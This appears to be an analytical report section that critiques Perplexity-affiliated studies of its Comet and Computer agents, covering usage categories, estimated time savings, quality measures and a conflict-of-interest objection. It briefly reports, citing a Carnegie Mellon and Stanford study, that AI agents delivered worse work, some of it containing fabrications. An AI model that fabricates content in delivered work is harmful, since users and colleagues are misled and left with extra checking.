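Most of the numbers about Perplexity's agents come from two papers that Jeremy Yang of Harvard wrote with Perplexity employees, the first about Comet and the second about Computer. Both show what tasks people gave these products, which came after Labs, and the second also estimates how much time those people saved. Neither paper tested Labs, so they can't show whether its dashboards and reports were any good.

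### What people asked Comet to do

Yang and colleagues studied millions of desktop Comet users, who made hundreds of millions of queries between the browser's launch in July 2025 and 22 October. A query counted as agentic only if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email or calendar service. Searching the web and running code did not count, so this definition excludes most of what Labs did.

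The researchers then picked 100,000 of the agent's users and had software sort their agentic queries by topic. Productivity accounted for 36% of the queries, learning for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. On a reference set of 1,000 queries, the software identified the correct topic 89% of the time and the correct task 81% of the time, so the topic shares are more reliable than the task shares.

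The "productivity" category includes changing account settings and unsubscribing from promotional emails, as well as office work. Overall, 55% of queries were personal and 30% were professional. The most common single task, at 9%, was help with course exercises.

People in digital technology were the largest occupational group, making up 28% of those who tried the agent. Richer and better-educated countries used it more. The first people to get Comet, in July, made nine times as many agentic queries each as those who got it in October, but they had about 15 weeks to make them and the October group had three, which probably explains much of the gap.

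These query counts don't show whether Comet did the work well. Someone who asks three times for a flight and gives up adds more queries to the total than someone who gets the right flight on the first try. The count also includes some queries that were never meant for the agent. In internal tests, about one in ten of the queries that switched on browser control should not have done so. Yang and colleagues did not claim to measure performance, and they left the study of the agent's common failures to later research.

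### Computer against Search

The second paper, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), is an attempt to measure results as well as use. Yang wrote it with three Perplexity employees, Kate Zyskowski, Noah Yonack and Jerry Ma. It compares Computer with Search, the original answer engine, from 27 February to 27 May 2026.

People tend to give an agent harder jobs than they give a search engine, which makes a simple comparison unfair. The study therefore looked for users who had typed almost the same opening request into both products. It kept pairs that scored above 0.99 on a similarity measure where identical requests score 1, and sampled 10,000 pairs from 8,357 users. It included only Computer sessions that went beyond research, for example by running code or creating a file.

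Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. A few long jobs raised Computer's average; its median was 9 minutes. Fewer than 5% of these sessions lasted more than three hours, though Perplexity had advertised jobs that could run for hours or even months. A typical Computer session was about as long as a short Labs job, at least for requests that people also tried in Search.

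Users also stayed involved after handing over the work. They sent an average of 5.3 messages in a Computer session, compared with 2.8 in Search, and Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, most often to ask for approval. Users stopped Computer about as rarely as they stopped Search, in under 4% of sessions. The paper presents this low rate as a sign of trust, but it could equally mean that people had gone to do something else.

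The paper also reports that Computer's cumulative queries reached 84 times their first-week total in 90 days. Steady use alone would have brought them to about 13 times that total, so Computer's average week was about six and a half times as busy as its first. That is still fast growth, but in the first week only subscribers to the $200 plan had access.

### Where the time savings come from

According to the paper, Computer cut the average time for a task by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94%. The 36 minutes consist of Computer's 26 minutes of running time and an assumed 10 minutes for the user to write the request and review the result. The 269 minutes are an estimate, made without timing anyone, of how long a person with only Search would need to do the rest of the task by hand.

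That estimate comes from giving each of Computer's actions a value in human minutes. Running a terminal command counts as 5 minutes, editing a file as 10, writing a new file as 15 and exporting a file as 2. Web searches count as zero because Search already does them. By this method, Computer saves a person 77 minutes if it writes one file, edits it three times, runs six commands and exports the result.

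Computer's mistakes inflate the estimate of human work. If it introduces a bug and needs two more edits and two more commands to fix it, the estimate rises by 30 minutes, even though a person might never have made that bug. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes people would follow the same procedure as Computer.

They checked the result in two other ways. A language model given only the text of each request estimated an average of 227 minutes, which avoids the problem with bugs but is still a guess. They also interviewed 25 active users, who reported speedups ranging from 5 times to more than 300 times. Active users are likely to be the people the product suits, and few will remember accurately how long a job used to take.

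The 10 minutes of human effort may be the weakest assumption. Spread over 5.3 messages, it allows less than two minutes to write each one and read the reply. The authors calculate that this allowance could be 24 times larger before the average time advantage disappeared. This supports the finding that there is a saving, but the size of the saving is more sensitive to the assumption. With two hours of checking and corrections instead of 10 minutes, the total would be 146 minutes and the saving would fall from 87% to about 46%.

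Checking also matters to the paper's theory of which jobs suit an agent. In the theory, a task with *s* steps has a total cost of *f* + *ms*, where *f* is a fixed cost and *m* is the cost per step. An agent has a higher fixed cost than a chatbot, because the user must specify the whole job and review the outcome, but a lower cost per step. It becomes the better choice once the number of steps exceeds the difference in fixed costs divided by the difference in costs per step. In the paper's made-up example, the agent has a fixed cost of 18 and a step cost of 1, while the chatbot has a fixed cost of 1 and a step cost of 17. The total for a one-step task is 19 with the agent and 18 with the chatbot, and for a ten-step task it is 28 with the agent and 171 with the chatbot.

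This is a sensible way to think about delegation, and it explains why people don't need Computer for simple lookups, such as the name of a capital city. But the theory treats the effort of review as fixed, and a workbook with ten sheets takes longer to check than a single table. If some of the checking grows with the number of steps, the agent's advantage shrinks most on long jobs, where the paper finds the largest savings. The paper reports that each extra action by Computer widened the time gap by about 2.4 minutes. That result is to be expected, because the paper's main estimate of human time is a sum over those same actions, but the language model's estimates also showed the gap widening.

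### Quality and scope

The paper measures quality by what users did after each response, counting a complaint, a correction or a repeated request as dissatisfaction. Medium or high dissatisfaction followed 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's, which the paper reports as a 55% reduction. With mild dissatisfaction included, the rates were 10.8% and 16.6%.

A user who is happy with a spreadsheet that contains a wrong formula isn't counted as dissatisfied. The DataCamp tester found faults in Labs' football dashboard by checking its contents closely, and this method would detect such faults only if users did the same and then complained. The matching may also favour Computer. People often repeat a request in a second tool because the first gave a poor result, so if many users tried Search first, the sample would overrepresent Search's failures.

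Yang and colleagues report that Computer shifts users' follow-up messages towards checking and extending the work. Verification rose from 9.7% of follow-ups to 10.5%, and requests to add something rose from 12.5% to 14.2%. They describe users as moving from operator to supervisor, but these are small changes in the messages users sent.

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) think the more important change is in the kind of work people attempt, an argument they made to Harvard Business Review readers in *Research*. In the paper, 59% of Computer queries fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of Search queries. Half of Computer queries were requests for something new, such as a report or code, compared with about a quarter of Search queries.

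Both comparisons are biased towards Computer. The researchers didn't have users' job titles, so they inferred each person's occupation from the most frequent topic of that person's searches. Searches will naturally match the inferred occupation, which probably accounts for some of the nine-point gap. The sample behind the second comparison included only Computer sessions that had used tools such as code or file creation, so it was bound to contain many requests to create things.

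### The objection from PPC Land

PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, objected that Perplexity had supplied the data, both products and three of the four authors. The study compares the company's basic tier with its premium one and includes no competitor. PPC Land called the matching sound and didn't accuse anyone of inventing figures. It argued that a company's favourable results about its own products deserve less weight, particularly when the quality score depends on users' reactions and the time savings depend on modelling.

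The fourth author, Jeremy Yang, has since become less independent too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Jeremy Yang* (2026), an announcement for a talk on 30 July, lists Yang as a member of Perplexity's technical staff and a former assistant professor at Harvard. It gives no starting date, so it doesn't show whether the move was already planned when the paper came out in June.

PPC Land's objection matters most for the results that depend on the authors' choices: how many minutes a terminal command is worth, how long a user spends checking, and what counts as dissatisfaction. Other reasonable choices would have given smaller savings, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis because Perplexity's data is private. The objection matters much less for the running times and the number of pauses, which come fairly directly from the company's logs. The finding that Computer does far more work per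 request than Search is also hardly surprising, since Perplexity built it to do that.

PPC Land also lists lawsuits over how Perplexity gathers content. They are a reason to be wary of the company, but they have little bearing on whether a task took 36 minutes.

In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a summary of the paper of the same title, Yang concedes several of the technical points but does not discuss the company's interest in the result. Yang says the savings should be read as "approximate orders of magnitude", that the users were mostly early adopters at ease with AI, and that the matched requests exclude the many Computer jobs with no close equivalent in Search. Yang expects the gains on those jobs to be even larger because they tend to be more complex. That may be right about the time saved, but an agent also has more chances to make mistakes on complex work.

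Yang also argues that Search is a demanding baseline because earlier studies had found that chatbots save people time. Labs would have been a more demanding baseline because it could already run code and make files. Much of what the paper credits to Computer may therefore have been available to a $20 subscriber nine months earlier. The paper's account of Perplexity's products goes from Search to Comet to Computer and omits Labs.

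### Evidence from outside the company

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared people and agents doing the same work, which the Perplexity paper did not do. According to PPC Land, it tested 48 workers and four agent systems on 16 tasks. The study was not about Perplexity's products. The agents were 88% to 97% faster than the average worker and cost 90% to 96% less, very close to Perplexity's estimates. But their work was worse, and some of it contained fabrications.

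The same study found that workers who used AI to help with parts of their usual process became 24% more efficient, while those who used it to automate the work became 18% slower, largely because of the time they spent checking and debugging. This casts serious doubt on the assumption of 10 minutes' oversight. Even if an agent finishes in a tenth of the time, checking its work can make the whole task take longer. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so the slowdown may well be smaller now, but users still need to check the results.

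Other people do some of the checking. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a November case study of engineers with coding agents, found that 55% of the 299 people who answered had dealt with colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. Dealing with it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. The Perplexity paper counts only the user's time, so it would leave out an hour that a colleague spends sorting out a dashboard.

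The engineers' answers do support the claim about scope. They were asked in the survey for work they had done only because the agent existed, and 36% of the 44 usable answers described an unfamiliar codebase, language or field. Only one person said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. This is better evidence than the nine-point gap in the Perplexity paper because it comes from people describing their own jobs, though the wording of the question made such answers more likely.

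In another Carnegie Mellon study, 31 people tried two agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. They were impressed but ran into usability problems. This study didn't include Perplexity's agents either.

A benchmark with graded answers would measure quality better than users' reactions do. Yang worked with Perplexity staff on one called DRACO, which the HBS AI Institute at Harvard has written about. It grades deep research for accuracy, completeness and objectivity. But Perplexity was involved in this one too, and a benchmark for research can't show whether a dashboard's buttons work.

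### Nine months with Computer

Karo (2026), a customer who writes the newsletter Product with Attitude, reviewed Computer after nine months of almost daily use in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*. Karo scored it 9 out of 10 for turning research into a finished deliverable and 7 for building small apps and dashboards. First versions of the apps came quickly, but the apps then got stuck in "expensive deployment loops". Reviewers of Labs had also preferred its reports to its apps, so app building may be a lasting weakness.

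Karo gave cost predictability the lowest score, 5. Perplexity charges for Computer's work in credits, and the number a task uses can vary widely. In May the company added previews of Computer's plan and a live credit count, and in September it added a setting for Computer's level of effort. It also introduced monthly spending caps. Karo found these useful but still advised developers who need a firm price per task to look elsewhere.

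The 2026 paper helps explain why Perplexity charges this way. It puts the cost of the AI models at $4 to $10 per Computer task, compared with 5 cents for Search. At those rates, a $20 subscription, which once bought 50 Labs queries, would cover the models for two to five tasks a month, with nothing left for Perplexity's other costs.

Karo also gave recurring jobs a 7, warning that "runs need checking". The overall score was 7.5, and Karo recommended the product for research-heavy work that the user reviews before it goes out. This is one enthusiast's opinion, and it didn't use a common set of tasks, but nine months is long enough to get past the first impressive demonstration.

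Computer also changed during that time. Karo counted three different models handling orchestration in the first 68 days, all within or just before the period that the Perplexity paper covers, so the paper's averages mix several versions of Computer.
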